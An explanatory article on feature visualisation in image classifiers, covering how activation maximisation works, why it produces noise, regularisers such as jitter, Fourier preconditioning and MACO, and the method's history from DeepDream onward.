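# Feature visualisation and the building blocks of interpretability in neural vision models

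## What is inside a vision network, and three ways to look at it

Feature visualisation is a method for studying neural networks that process images. A computer generates a picture that strongly activates a chosen part of a trained network, and a person inspects the picture to judge what that part responds to. The method belongs to interpretability, the branch of machine learning that tries to explain how trained networks arrive at their outputs. This is hard to explain because nobody writes the network's rules by hand. Training gradually adjusts millions of numerical weights until the outputs match the labels of example images, but it doesn't produce a description of what the weights do.

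### From pixels to a cube of activations

A photograph enters a network as a grid of numbers. GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, is an image classifier from Google that visualisation researchers have often studied. It takes an image of 224 × 224 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) lists the size of every layer, which makes it easy to follow an image through the network.

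The first layer is a convolution, which slides a small window (7 × 7 pixels in GoogLeNet) across the image. At each stop it multiplies the values inside the window by a fixed set of weights, called a filter, adds up the products, and sets any negative total to zero. The result is high where the patch resembles the filter's pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle. GoogLeNet's first layer has 64 filters and moves the window two pixels at a time, so its output has 112 × 112 positions with 64 numbers at each. Later convolutions apply the same operation to the output of earlier layers. Pooling layers keep only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, halving the grid's width and height. As the grid shrinks, the number of filters grows, so the output measures 28 × 28 × 256, later 14 × 14 × 528 and finally 7 × 7 × 1,024. A window in a late layer therefore covers a large part of the original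 photograph, which is why late layers can respond to a dog's head while early ones respond to edges.

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan et al., 2018) pictures the output of a layer as a cube. Two axes give the position in the image and the third gives the filter. Each cell holds an activation, the number that one neuron outputs for a given image. A neuron is one feature detector at one position. A channel is a slice of the cube with the same detector at every position, and a column through the cube holds everything the layer has computed about one position. The 14 × 14 × 528 layer, usually called mixed4d, has 103,488 neurons but only 528 channels. Since all neurons in a channel share their weights, researchers mostly visualise whole channels. "Unit" is the general word for anything in a network whose response is a single number, such as a neuron, the average of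 a channel, a weighted combination of neurons or the score of a class.

### Logits and gradients

Near its output, GoogLeNet averages each of its 1,024 final channels over that channel's 49 positions. A final layer turns these averages into 1,000 raw scores, called logits, one for each class. The softmax function then exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials, so the outputs add up to one and can be used as probabilities.

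The difference between logits and probabilities matters when the unit to be visualised is a class. The probability of "Labrador retriever" goes up when its own logit rises, but also when the other 999 fall. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) tried both targets in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* and got clear pictures only from logits, which they attributed to this effect of the other classes. Olah and collaborators also got better pictures from logits in *Feature Visualization* (2017), though they thought it possible that softmax is simply harder to optimise through. One argument for probabilities comes from Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), who point out in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* that a picture made to raise the "hartebeest" logit is likely to raise the "impala" logit too, since the two antelopes look alike, and so may not show anything particular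 to hartebeests.

Most of the methods below use the gradient with respect to the input. During training, the backpropagation algorithm calculates how much the network's error would change if each weight changed slightly. The same algorithm can instead hold the weights fixed and calculate how quickly a chosen activation changes with each pixel value. For a GoogLeNet input, a single backward pass computes all 150,528 of these rates.

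Simonyan and colleagues explain what these numbers mean by starting with a linear classifier, whose score for an image I is S(I) = w · I + b. The size of each weight in w measures the importance of its pixel. A deep network is far from linear, but it is roughly linear close to a particular image, and the gradient at that image takes the place of w. Because this approximation holds only close to the image, the gradient describes the effect of tiny changes to the pixels and can be a poor guide to what would happen if someone removed the dog altogether.

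### ImageNet, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer

A network's training images affect what its units respond to, and in this field those images usually come from ImageNet. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories, which ImageNet's makers took from WordNet, a lexical database of English. A yearly competition used a subset of 1,000 categories with about 1.2 million training images, and researchers usually mean this subset when they say "ImageNet". GoogLeNet won in 2014 with an ensemble of seven networks, whose five best guesses missed the correct label for 6.67% of the test images.

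ImageNet has quirks that show up in visualisations. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, note that dog breeds make up more than 10% of the dataset, which probably helps explain why networks trained on it have many detectors for snouts and ears. They also estimate that 15% to 21% of the validation images show objects from several classes, although each image has only one label. Some labels are themselves muddled. The class "tiger cat" contains striped house cats, small wild cats and actual tigers, and a newer model, OpenCLIP, classified 23.8% of the class's training images as tigers. A picture generated for the "tiger cat" logit can only reflect what that label covered, so if the picture looks odd, the data may be at fault.

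ResNet-50 is the other convolutional network that researchers often visualise. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, found that adding layers to a plain network could make it worse, even on the images it was trained on. On validation images, a plain 34-layer network had an error of 28.54%, against 27.94% for an 18-layer one. They addressed this with shortcut connections. Each block of layers computes a function F of its input x, and the network adds the input back, so the block outputs F(x) + x. If a block has nothing useful to add, F can learn to output zero, and x passes through unchanged. With shortcuts, the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.03%, and an ensemble of residual networks won the 2015 competition. ResNet-50 stacks 16 such blocks and ends in a cube of 7 × 7 × 2,048. Its activations can be pictured as cubes, as in GoogLeNet, but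 the cube after each block is the sum of what the block computed and the block's input.

With the vision transformer the picture fits less well. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, took the transformer, an architecture developed for text, and applied it to images with as few changes as possible. Their network cuts the image into square patches, often of 16 × 16 pixels, so that an image of 224 × 224 yields 196 of them. A learned matrix turns each patch into a vector called a token, with 768 numbers in the smallest version, and the network adds a learned "position embedding" that marks where the patch came from. One further token, the class token, stands for no patch at all. Each layer then performs two steps:

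- self-attention, in which every token takes in a weighted mixture of information from all the tokens;
- a small network that processes each token separately.

After the last layer the network computes its logits from the class token alone.

Laying the 196 patch tokens back on a 14 × 14 grid gives something like a cube. But the number at a given grid position may not describe that part of the image, because attention can mix information from the whole image in the first layer. A neuron in a convolutional network can respond only to the region that its windows cover. Convolutional networks also have locality built in, while a transformer has to learn it from data. Trained on ImageNet alone, the transformers scored a few percentage points below ResNets of similar size. After training on 303 million images, the largest reached 88.55% accuracy on ImageNet, slightly above the best convolutional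 networks of the time.

### Three questions about one photograph

GoogLeNet gives a high score for "Labrador retriever" to a photograph of a puppy and a kitten side by side. A channel in its middle layers activates strongly at the puppy's ear. A researcher may want to know what this channel responds to in general, or whether it contributed to the score, and the two questions require different tools.

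One way to begin is to run a large collection of images through the network and look at those that activate the channel most. These images, called dataset examples, are real, and they show the kind of input the channel receives in practice. If they are all spaniels and hounds, the channel might be responding to the ears, brown fur or a whole dog's head. Nguyen and colleagues describe a unit activated by a picture of a bird on a branch, where nobody can tell whether the bird or the branch is responsible. They add that the common practice of looking at the top nine images may reveal only one of several things a unit responds to, and that the most informative image may not be in the collection.

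Feature visualisation instead searches for the image that would activate the channel most, whether or not such a photograph exists. The standard procedure starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels along the gradient of the channel's activation. If ears appear without dogs attached, that is evidence that the channel responds to the ears themselves, since the procedure changes pixels only to raise the activation. However, the finished image may be quite unlike anything the network encounters in use. It also can't explain why the photograph of the puppy got its score, because that photograph played no part in making it.

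Attribution estimates how much each part of a given image contributed to a given output. The simplest form is the saliency map of Simonyan and colleagues, who take the gradient of the class's logit with respect to the image and map its largest magnitude among the three colour channels at each pixel. Zeiler and Fergus, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), covered up parts of the image and recorded how the classifier's output changed. Either kind of map might highlight a puppy's head without showing whether the shape of the ear or the colour of the fur made the difference.

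*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* set out to close this gap by applying attribution to the cube of activations as well as to pixels. It estimates a neuron's effect on a logit by multiplying the neuron's activation by the gradient of the logit with respect to that neuron. With a visualisation attached to each channel, the explanation becomes "a floppy ear, here, raised the score for Labrador retriever". This explanation is only as good as the visualisation and the attribution behind it, and Olah, Satyanarayan and their collaborators said that no attribution method was clearly right and that all of them were probably somewhat wrong. Some older papers use "feature visualisation" to mean attribution, which can confuse newcomers.

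### Where the methods came from

The idea of finding out what a cell does by looking for the image that excites it most, which neuroscientists call its preferred stimulus, is older than deep learning. *The life of the cortical column* (Haueis, 2016) recounts how the physiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel were recording from a single cell in a cat's visual cortex in 1958. They showed the cat light and dark spots for hours, but the loudspeaker that played the cell's signals stayed quiet. When they slid in a glass slide with a black dot on it, the cell "went off like a machine gun". The edge of the slide had cast a thin moving shadow, and the cell was responding to a line at that angle, a stimulus Hubel and Wiesel had not thought to try.

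In an artificial network, one can search for a unit's preferred stimulus systematically because the gradient is available. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) introduced this search as activation maximisation in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. It finds the input x of fixed magnitude ρ that maximises the unit's activation h(x), or x* = arg max h(x) subject to ‖x‖ = ρ. Their networks were small and not convolutional, and the data were handwritten digits and patches of natural images 12 pixels wide. They started the search from nine random images for each unit and were surprised that most starts led to roughly the same pattern, so each unit seemed to have a single preferred pattern. With patches 20 pixels wide, the searches no longer agreed. They doubted that the approach would scale to large images, though they had some hope for convolutional networks.

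This hope was justified four years later, when Simonyan and colleagues generated recognisable pictures for classes of a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. Each picture jumbled together several aspects of its class.

These methods reached the general public in June 2015. In *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) started from a photograph instead of noise and amplified whatever a whole layer was already responding to, rather than a chosen unit. A cloud that faintly resembled a bird became more like a bird with each pass. The pictures showed strokes and ornaments when they amplified low layers, and animals and pagodas for high layers. They released the code two weeks later, in *DeepDream* (2015), and the pictures became known by that name. In the original post, they also generated images for the class "dumbbell", which came with muscular arms attached. They guessed that the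 network had perhaps never been shown a dumbbell without somebody holding it. They did not check the training images, but a test-set score would hardly reveal this sort of fault.

Two articles in the online journal Distill went back to using the technique for explanation. *Feature Visualization* (2017) showed pictures for every channel of GoogLeNet. Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) wrote in a blog post that these pictures left out how the neurons connect to what the network does in practice, and *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) was written to explain this. The 2018 article used GoogLeNet because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful, for reasons not yet understood, so one should not assume from either article that other networks will be as easy to interpret. *Synthesizing images to map neural networks to the human brain* (2025) still used GoogLeNet to generate images for brain-scanning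 experiments, partly because it gave the most varied and interesting ones in pilot studies.

By then researchers had also brought the method back to animals. Gradients can't be computed through a living brain, so *XDream* (short for "extending DeepDream") instead uses an evolutionary search, which breeds new images from those that made a neuron fire most. In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, Wang and Ponce (2026) used the responses of macaque neurons to steer two image generators in this way, one that produces textures and one that produces realistic objects. In the primary visual cortex, all ten texture searches succeeded and none of the ten object searches did. In the posterior inferotemporal cortex, further along the visual pathway, the two kinds of search succeeded about equally often (67 and 65 times out of 106). For one neuron there, one generator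 arrived at a brown curved surface and the other at a bird on grass, and the neuron fired about as strongly for both. Many visual neurons respond to photographs with no obvious connection, such as a centipede, a truck and a bridge. Wang and Ponce think this is often because the images share a small local feature, like the curve of the bird's neck, though they do not rule out that some neurons really do respond to unrelated things.

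## Generating an image that excites a unit

Activation maximisation follows the gradient in a short loop:

1. Take a trained network and fix its weights.
2. Fill an image x with random noise.
3. Run the network on x and record the activation a(x) of the chosen unit.
4. Compute the gradient ∂a/∂x by backpropagation.
5. Move every pixel value a small step uphill, x ← x + η ∂a/∂x, where η is the step size.
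6. Go back to step 3, and stop when the activation no longer rises much or after a set number of steps.

The activation has many peaks as a function of the image, and the loop climbs only one near its starting point. After each step, Erhan and colleagues rescaled the image to the average magnitude of the images in their dataset, and they found that one step size worked for all the units in a layer. They also maximised the unit's total input, before the nonlinearity. This avoids a problem in networks that set negative totals to zero, where a unit that outputs zero for the starting noise also has a gradient of zero, so the search cannot start. Simonyan and colleagues started from a blank image and maximised S(x) − λ‖x‖², the class score minus a penalty on large pixel values.

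Pixel values need a limit. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, point out that in a network without normalisation layers, stretching the range of pixel values scales the activations by the same factor. Without a limit, the loop could keep raising the activation just by adding contrast. They cap each pixel's intensity. With the cap alone, many pixels ended up at the maximum, so they also add a penalty on the sixth power of the intensity, which is small for ordinary pixels and grows steeply for bright ones.

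### Choosing the target

Step 3 does not specify which number to maximise. *Feature Visualization* lists five common choices. In the table, z is the channel number within a layer, x and y give a position, and k is a class.

| Target | Quantity to maximise | What the image tends to contain |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | layer[x, y, z] | The feature once, at one place |
| Channel | layer[:, :, z], averaged over positions | Copies of the feature everywhere |
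| Whole layer | The sum of layer[:, :, :]² | Whatever the layer already responded to in the starting image |
| Logit | The score of class k before softmax | Objects of the class, or parts of them |
| Probability | The softmax output for class k | Often noise, unless a strong image prior constrains it |

*Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018) explains that an image optimised for a channel fills up with copies of the channel's feature because every pixel lies close to the centre of several neurons' windows. The copies are therefore not evidence that the channel responds more strongly to repeated features. An image optimised for a single neuron doesn't show which areas affect the neuron strongly and which hardly matter. To reveal this, the same article gives each pixel an opacity as well as a colour, blends the image with a new random background at every step, and multiplies the objective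 by one minus the average opacity. Areas that make little difference to the neuron then turn transparent.

The square in the whole-layer target explains DeepDream's behaviour. The gradient of Σa² is 2Σa ∂a/∂x, so each neuron's gradient with respect to the image is weighted by how active the neuron already is.

Vision transformers have no channels in the strict sense. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, combine the numbers at the same index in every token and treat the result as a channel.

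A case with only two classes shows why logits usually give better pictures than probabilities. If their logits are 1 and 0, the first class has a probability of 0.73. Lowering the second logit to −4 raises that probability to 0.99, although the first logit hasn't moved and the image need not look any more like the first class. In general, with z for the logits and p for the probabilities, the gradient is

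∂pₖ/∂x = pₖ (∂zₖ/∂x − Σⱼ pⱼ ∂zⱼ/∂x).

The sum inside the brackets pushes the image away from classes that currently score well. Separately, the factor pₖ in front makes the first steps tiny, because with 1,000 classes it starts near 0.001. *Feature Visualization* (Olah et al.) also tried a mathematically equivalent target using the LogSumExp trick, which is generally easier to optimise. It did no better than raw probabilities, which is weak evidence against the idea that softmax is simply hard to optimise through.

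Erhan and colleagues checked whether each finished image was specific to its unit by feeding it back into the network and recording the responses of the other units. Most images activated mainly the unit they were made for. Their networks were small, though, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that in a large classifier another unit in the same layer may be more active than the target.

### Why the bare procedure produces noise

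With no constraint on the image, the loop reaches very high activations, but the images are of little use. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014), gradient ascent on the probabilities of 20 ImageNet classes quickly pushed the network's confidence above 99.99%, but the images were unrecognisable. According to *Feature Visualization*, tuning the step size doesn't fix this. A long run will bring out some of what the unit really detects, but fine, dense patterns still dominate the image.

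Part of the cause is how networks shrink their grids. A convolution with a stride of two moves its window two positions at a time, so different pixels are multiplied by different weights. As an example, *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) applies a 2 × 2 filter with the weights 1, 1, 1 and −1 to a 16 × 16 image of ones. At a stride of two the windows don't overlap, so each pixel is multiplied by only one weight. The gradient of the summed output is therefore −1 at one pixel in each 2 × 2 block and +1 at the other three, and gradient ascent would add this regular grid to the image. The 1 × 1 convolutions with a stride of two in ResNet-50 are an extreme case. *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) points out that such a layer uses only a quarter of its input positions and passes no gradient to the rest.

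Max-pooling has a similar effect, because it passes the gradient only to the largest value in each neighbourhood. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) measured the share of fine patterns in the gradient at each layer on the way back through a ResNet-50. This share jumped at each max-pooling layer. An untrained ResNet-50 behaved in much the same way, so training can't be the main reason. Replacing max-pooling with average pooling, which spreads the gradient evenly over the neighbourhood, weakened the fine patterns. The paper is about attribution, but feature visualisation gets its gradient from the same backward pass.

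Downsampling probably doesn't fully explain the noise, since the noise also resembles adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that make a network give a wrong answer. The procedure for making them is almost the same as activation maximisation. Nguyen and colleagues describe how starting from a photograph of a school bus instead of noise can produce a picture that still looks like a school bus but that the network labels "ostrich". Zhu and Cangelosi used 30 steps of gradient ascent to make networks label a picture of a ladybird "monarch butterfly". On a scale from 0 to 1, they allowed each pixel value to change by at most 0.01 for a ResNet and 0.05 for a vision transformer. The changes for the transformer formed a visible grid, possibly because it cuts its input into patches.

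Some of this "noise" may be meaningful. The research project Explainable Intelligent Systems objects in an essay that nobody has shown these fine patterns to be absent from natural images. If photographs contain them, the network may be using them to classify, and a method that removes them would leave out part of what the network responds to. Muzellec and colleagues found some evidence against this. They filtered the fine patterns out of the gradient and used the remainder to predict how a small change to the image would affect a classifier's output. The predictions were nearly as accurate as with the full gradient. But this result concerned small changes, and gradient ascent takes hundreds of steps, so it can end far from any ordinary photograph.

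### A two-pixel example

An image of two pixels is enough to show how a fine pattern takes over and what it costs to suppress it. If the pixel values are p and q, the same image can be described by a smooth component s = (p + q)/√2, which is large when both pixels are bright, and a difference component d = (p − q)/√2, which is large when one is bright and the other dark. Suppose that the unit's activation is s + 3d, so that it is three times as sensitive to the difference as to the overall brightness. With a mild penalty on large values, the objective is

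J = s + 3d − (s² + d²)/2.

The slope of J is 1 − s in the smooth direction and 3 − d in the difference direction. Both are zero at s = 1 and d = 3, so this is the optimum. It has neighbouring pixel values of 2.83 and −1.41, a strong contrast in which the smooth part is barely visible.

Subtracting a further penalty of (9/2)d² changes the slope for d to 3 − 10d and moves the optimum to d = 0.3, while s stays at 1. The pixels are now 0.92 and 0.49, so the image is fairly smooth, but the activation drops from 10 to 1.9.

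Reducing the 3 to 0.3 is an improvement if the 3 came from strided layers further down. But if the unit is an edge detector and the 3 comes from its training, the same penalty shrinks a real edge. A penalty of this kind depends only on the size of d, regardless of what caused it.

### Total variation and blurring

Total variation penalises differences between neighbouring pixels across a whole image. In the version of Mahendran and Vedaldi, leaving out constants, it is

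R(x) = Σ [(x(v, u+1) − x(v, u))² + (x(v+1, u) − x(v, u))²]^(β/2),

where v is the row and u the column. The exponent β matters a good deal. With β = 1, a rise in brightness from 0 to 1 along a row costs 1 whether it happens in a single jump or in ten steps of 0.1, so sharp edges cost no more than gradual ones. With β = 2, the jump still costs 1 but the ten small steps together cost only 0.1, so the optimisation prefers gradual changes. One might expect β = 1 to be the better choice for this reason. In practice it left isolated spikes, because a sharp change is cheap when it surrounds a very small area. Values of 1.5 and 2 removed the spikes and made the image blurrier, and Mahendran and Vedaldi settled on 2.

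Blurring the image after every step is simpler to program:

x ← G * (x + η ∂a/∂x),

where G * stands for smoothing with a small bell-shaped window. It seems to be a different kind of remedy, but Baust, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Regularization to Visualize Convolutional Neural Networks*, show that it amounts to a penalty on the squared slope of the image, which is the β = 2 case again. It therefore has the same cost, and edges fade along with the noise. A bilateral filter, which averages only pixels of similar colour, preserves edges better but has a contrast setting that somebody has to tune.

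The strength of blurring also depends on the step size, as *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* notes. In the two-pixel example (without the extra penalty), suppose that blurring removes 10% of d after every step. With η = 0.1, d settles at 1.42. With η = 0.01, the gradient restores less between blurs, and d settles at 0.25. Someone who lowers the step size for a more careful ascent therefore also gets a much smoother picture, and may misattribute the change.

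There is no agreed ranking of these regularisers. Baust and colleagues compared three of them on a related task: reconstructing 1,000 photographs from one network's activations and having a second network classify the results. When they reconstructed from VGG19, an older convolutional network, DenseNet121 correctly labelled 44.0% of the images made with total variation but only 13.8% of those made by smoothing both the image and the gradient. When they reconstructed from DenseNet121 and classified with VGG19, total variation scored 5.9% and the double smoothing 10.4%. A setting that works well on one network may therefore work poorly on another.

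### Random shifts, rotations and changes of scale

A different remedy is to look for an image that still activates the unit after small random changes. The target changes from a(x) to the average of a(τ(x)) over many transformations τ, such as shifts of a few pixels ("jitter"), small rotations and slight changes of size. The program approximates this average by drawing one random transformation at each step, so the variation averages out over many steps.

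Jitter helps because it suppresses fine patterns, such as thin stripes that alternate between bright and dark. If the image moves by one pixel, each bright stripe lands where a dark one was, and d changes sign. Half of the random shifts therefore increase d and half decrease it, so their effects cancel. A broad edge hardly changes when it moves by one pixel, so it remains. In a real network the cancellation is only partial, because many units respond to a pattern wherever it lies. Jitter also moves the image relative to the grid of strided layers. Mahendran and Vedaldi describe this as filling in between the pixels that those layers skip, and in their pictures for AlexNet's "tree frog" class, jitter produced larger and crisper shapes.

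Jitter takes little compute and keeps edges sharp, which makes it the most attractive of the simple remedies. However, the image can then show only what survives the transformations, so if a unit depends on the exact alignment of fine lines, the image will not show this. Jitter also overlaps with other remedies. Baust and colleagues saw no significant improvement when they added jitter and multiple scales to a procedure that already blurred the image.

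### Changing the coordinates and keeping the objective

One can also blur the gradient instead of the image: x ← x + η G * ∂a/∂x. Each contribution then passes through the blur only once, so a fine pattern that appears in the gradient at every step still builds up, but more slowly. The blur does not lower the pattern's score under the objective. In optimisation, such a change to the gradient is called a preconditioner.

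The two-pixel example makes the difference clear. Suppose the program stores the number u = 3d in place of d and climbs the original J. The slope with respect to u is a third of the slope with respect to d, and a change in u produces a change a third as large in d, so d now moves at a ninth of its former speed. After ten steps of size 0.1 from a blank image:

| | s | d |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary steps | 0.65 | 1.95 |
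| Steps in u | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| Both, after very many steps | 1 | 3 |

After ten steps, the second picture looks like one produced with a penalty. But the penalty moved the optimum to d = 0.3, whereas here the optimum is still s = 1 and d = 3, and the search reaches it if run for enough steps.

The same holds for a full image. If x = Pz, where P is an invertible matrix, each step of gradient ascent on z moves the image by η PPᵀ ∂a/∂x. Every image can still be written as Pz, so the objective has the same peaks at the same heights. But the search moves at different speeds and in different directions, which can change the peak it reaches if there are many. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* describes this using basins of attraction, the regions from which a search ends up at a given peak. Changing the coordinates makes some basins larger and others smaller.

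A good choice of P makes the statistics of ordinary photographs simple. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar values. Because this similarity is much the same all over the image, a Fourier transform, which rewrites the image as a sum of waves, gives coefficients that are uncorrelated with one another. (The components s and d are the Fourier coefficients of a two-pixel image.) Slow waves carry far more energy in photographs than fast ones, so *Feature Visualization* rescales the frequencies to have equal energy. By default, Lucent, a software library for feature visualisation, multiplies each coefficient by roughly one over its frequency, so a wave with 50 cycles across the image has a scale of 1/50. If the slopes are equal, ordinary gradient ascent moves this wave 1/2,500 as fast as a wave with one cycle. Most people instead use the optimiser Adam, which adjusts each coefficient's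 step to the recent size of its gradient and so brings the ratio closer to 1/50.

The Fourier parameterisation helps because of the rescaling. Without it, a Fourier transform only rotates the coordinates, and ordinary gradient ascent follows exactly the same path as it would in pixels. Zhu and Cangelosi credit the Fourier basis with suppressing noise, but their pseudocode contains no rescaling. The noise reduction presumably comes from a scaling that the pseudocode leaves out, or from the random transformations they also use.

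Colours need separate treatment because the red, green and blue values of a pixel mostly rise and fall together, and the Fourier transform doesn't change that. Olah and his co-authors measured the covariance matrix Σ of the three colours in the training images and factorised it as Σ = LLᵀ (a Cholesky decomposition). The program stores three uncorrelated numbers c for each Fourier coefficient and computes the colours as Lc. A typical step then changes a region's brightness more than its hue.

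By the argument above, neither of these is a penalty, but the distinction is less clear in practice because nobody runs the search to the end. *Feature Visualization* reports evidence on both sides. Ordinary gradient ascent kept improving as the number of steps grew exponentially, which suggests that it was slowly approaching a similar result. But with all other regularisers turned off, the preconditioner seemed to reduce the fine patterns. Stronger methods do restrict which images are possible. MACO fixes the strength of each wave at its level in real photographs, and other methods search only among the outputs of an image generator or diffusion model.

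### Several images for one unit

Each run produces one picture, and runs that start from different noise often produce similar pictures even when the unit responds to a variety of things. To get more variety, *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) starts from averages of real images, while *Feature Visualization* generates several images at once and rewards differences between them.

The measure of difference comes from research on artistic style transfer. For each image, one computes the Gram matrix G of a layer, whose entries are

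Gᵢⱼ = Σ over positions (x, y) of layer[x, y, i] · layer[x, y, j].

An entry is large when channels i and j are active at the same places. Because the sum runs over all positions, G records which features occur together and ignores where they occur, so moving the same dog to another corner doesn't count as variety. The diversity term is minus the sum, over all pairs of images a and b, of the cosine similarity of their Gram matrices:

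C = − Σₐ Σ_{b≠a} (Gₐ · G_b) / (‖Gₐ‖ ‖G_b‖).

The program maximises C together with the activation.

Adding a diversity term changed the interpretation of unit 143 in GoogLeNet's layer mixed4a. The image generated without it had two eyes and edges that curved downwards, which suggested that the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. With the term, some images had no eyes and one had edges that curved upwards, but they all had the texture of fur. Dataset examples broadly supported the interpretation that the unit detects fur texture. They included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur, which is good evidence for this interpretation because the spoon
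 has no dog's head. For unit 9 in layer mixed5a, the images generated with the term showed several types of ball.

The diversity term can add unrelated details, such as stray eyes, because it rewards any difference between images. It may also divide things up unnaturally. The ball pictures, for example, did not separate footballs cleanly from golf or tennis balls. Nguyen and colleagues ask how different the images should be, and by which measure, but nobody has a principled answer. Sometimes the variety is real and puzzling. The images for unit 55 in layer mixed4e showed cats, foxes and cars, which makes the unit polysemantic, meaning that it responds to unrelated things.

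### A usable recipe and the signs of failure

The settings that *Feature Visualization* used for most of its pictures are still a reasonable starting point for a convolutional network:

1. Choose a channel or a logit as the target.
2. Store the image as rescaled Fourier coefficients with decorrelated colours. Lucent does both by default, starts from noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, and applies a sigmoid function to keep colours between 0 and 1.
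3. At every step, pad the image by 16 pixels, shift it by up to 16 pixels, scale it by a random factor between 0.95 and 1.05, rotate it by up to 5 degrees, shift it again by up to 8 pixels, and crop the padding.
4. Run 2,560 steps of Adam with a learning rate of 0.05.
5. Repeat with the diversity term, and compare the results with dataset examples.

Zhu and Cangelosi use only 1,000 steps. Older penalties are still used. *SALVE* (2025) combines a penalty on pixel values, total variation and random transformations, and applies them to the features of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a few active features.

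A regular grid of dots means that fine patterns dominate the image, and stronger jitter or a steeper frequency scaling may help. If the image is smooth and vague, the penalties may be too strong, and measuring the activation is useful. The method has failed if the generated image activates the unit less than ordinary photographs do. A much higher activation is normal, but it means the image is not a typical example. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) applied the method to a model that predicts human brain responses. For a region that responds to faces, their images produced a predicted response about four times as high as a photograph of a face did. They describe such images as adversarial super-stimuli.

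Scattered fragments are expected in an image for a channel but are more worrying in one for a class. An image for "bell pepper" may contain pieces of several peppers and no whole one. Nguyen and colleagues give two possible reasons. The network may have learned only local cues such as shiny green skin, or it may have learned the whole shape, but adding another patch of skin is easier during optimisation than arranging the whole image. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* tested a remedy for the second case, a five-phase schedule that concentrates changes near the centre of the image for part of the run. It produced far fewer duplicates, which suggests that the optimisation was at least partly responsible, though the schedule itself favours a single central object whatever the cause of the duplicates.

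Some networks give poor pictures even with good settings. Zhu and Cangelosi got recognisable ladybirds from all four networks they tried, but the vision transformer's pictures were more diffuse than those from the convolutional networks. They suspect that larger models are harder to visualise. Their largest model was also their only transformer, so the difference could be due to its size, its architecture or both. The results of Baust and colleagues suggest that size isn't the only reason, because they found ResNet50 and DenseNet121 slightly harder to visualise than VGG19, which has many more weights than either.

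The hardest failure to notice is a clear, attractive picture that owes too much to the person who made it. Hand-designed regularisers may introduce biases from outside the network, as *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes. Explainable Intelligent Systems argues more sharply that researchers keep adjusting the procedure until the pictures make sense to them, so intelligible pictures are weak evidence that the network's features are intelligible. The essay compares this to running statistical analyses until one is significant. It accepts such adjustment as exploration, but argues that anyone testing whether units are interpretable must fix the procedure in advance. In practice, this could mean tuning the settings on a few units, then applying them unchanged to a random sample of the others and keeping the unintelligible results.

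## Using real images to keep visualisations readable

Nguyen and colleagues point out that penalties and random transformations make an image resemble photographs only locally, so they don't prevent scattered fragments like those of the bell pepper. The pictures were still fairly readable on older networks such as VGG, but they are much worse on newer ones. Later methods therefore rely on a stronger image prior, meaning a model or statistic of what real images look like. A stronger prior makes the pictures clearer, but it also makes it harder to tell which parts come from the network under study.

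### Fine patterns in newer networks

To investigate what goes wrong, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, generated ten images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet logits of a vision transformer. They used the rescaled Fourier coefficients of *Feature Visualization*, averaged the strength of each wave over the images, and compared it with the average for real ImageNet photographs. The generated images had far more energy in the fast waves. Images from VGG and from LeNet, a small early network, did not have this excess.

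Fel and colleagues argue that rescaling only delays the fast waves, which eventually appear in a deep network. This fits the two-pixel example, where rescaling only delayed the growth of the difference component d. Adding more random transformations did not solve the problem either. However, Fel and colleagues did not isolate depth as the cause, and the newer networks also differ from VGG in how they shrink the image.

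### MACO

Their remedy, called MACO (for "magnitude constrained optimisation"), turns the preference for slow waves into a fixed constraint. Each Fourier coefficient is a complex number r·e^(iφ). The magnitude r is the strength of the wave, and the phase φ determines where its crests lie. MACO sets every r to its average over a large set of photographs and optimises only the phases:

φ* = arg max E_τ[ a(τ(F⁻¹(r·e^(iφ)))) ],

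where F⁻¹ turns the coefficients back into an image and τ is a random transformation. The choice of phase comes from experiments on human vision, which found that people recognise objects mainly by phase. An edge, for instance, appears where the crests of many waves line up.

In the two-pixel image, a phase can only be a plus or a minus sign. If photographs have average magnitudes of 1 for s and 0.3 for d, there are four possible images, and the one with the highest activation has s = 1 and d = 0.3. The strong penalty on d led to the same image. But a unit that responds strongly enough to d can outweigh a penalty, whereas MACO fixes the magnitude of d for every unit. Even an image for a unit that responds to smooth surfaces must therefore contain an average amount of fine detail.

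MACO needs only two transformations, random noise and crops that cover about a quarter of the image on average, and it runs for 256 steps. It also produces a transparency map with almost no extra computation. It already has to compute the gradient at each pixel, so it averages these gradients over the run and fades out the areas where they were small.

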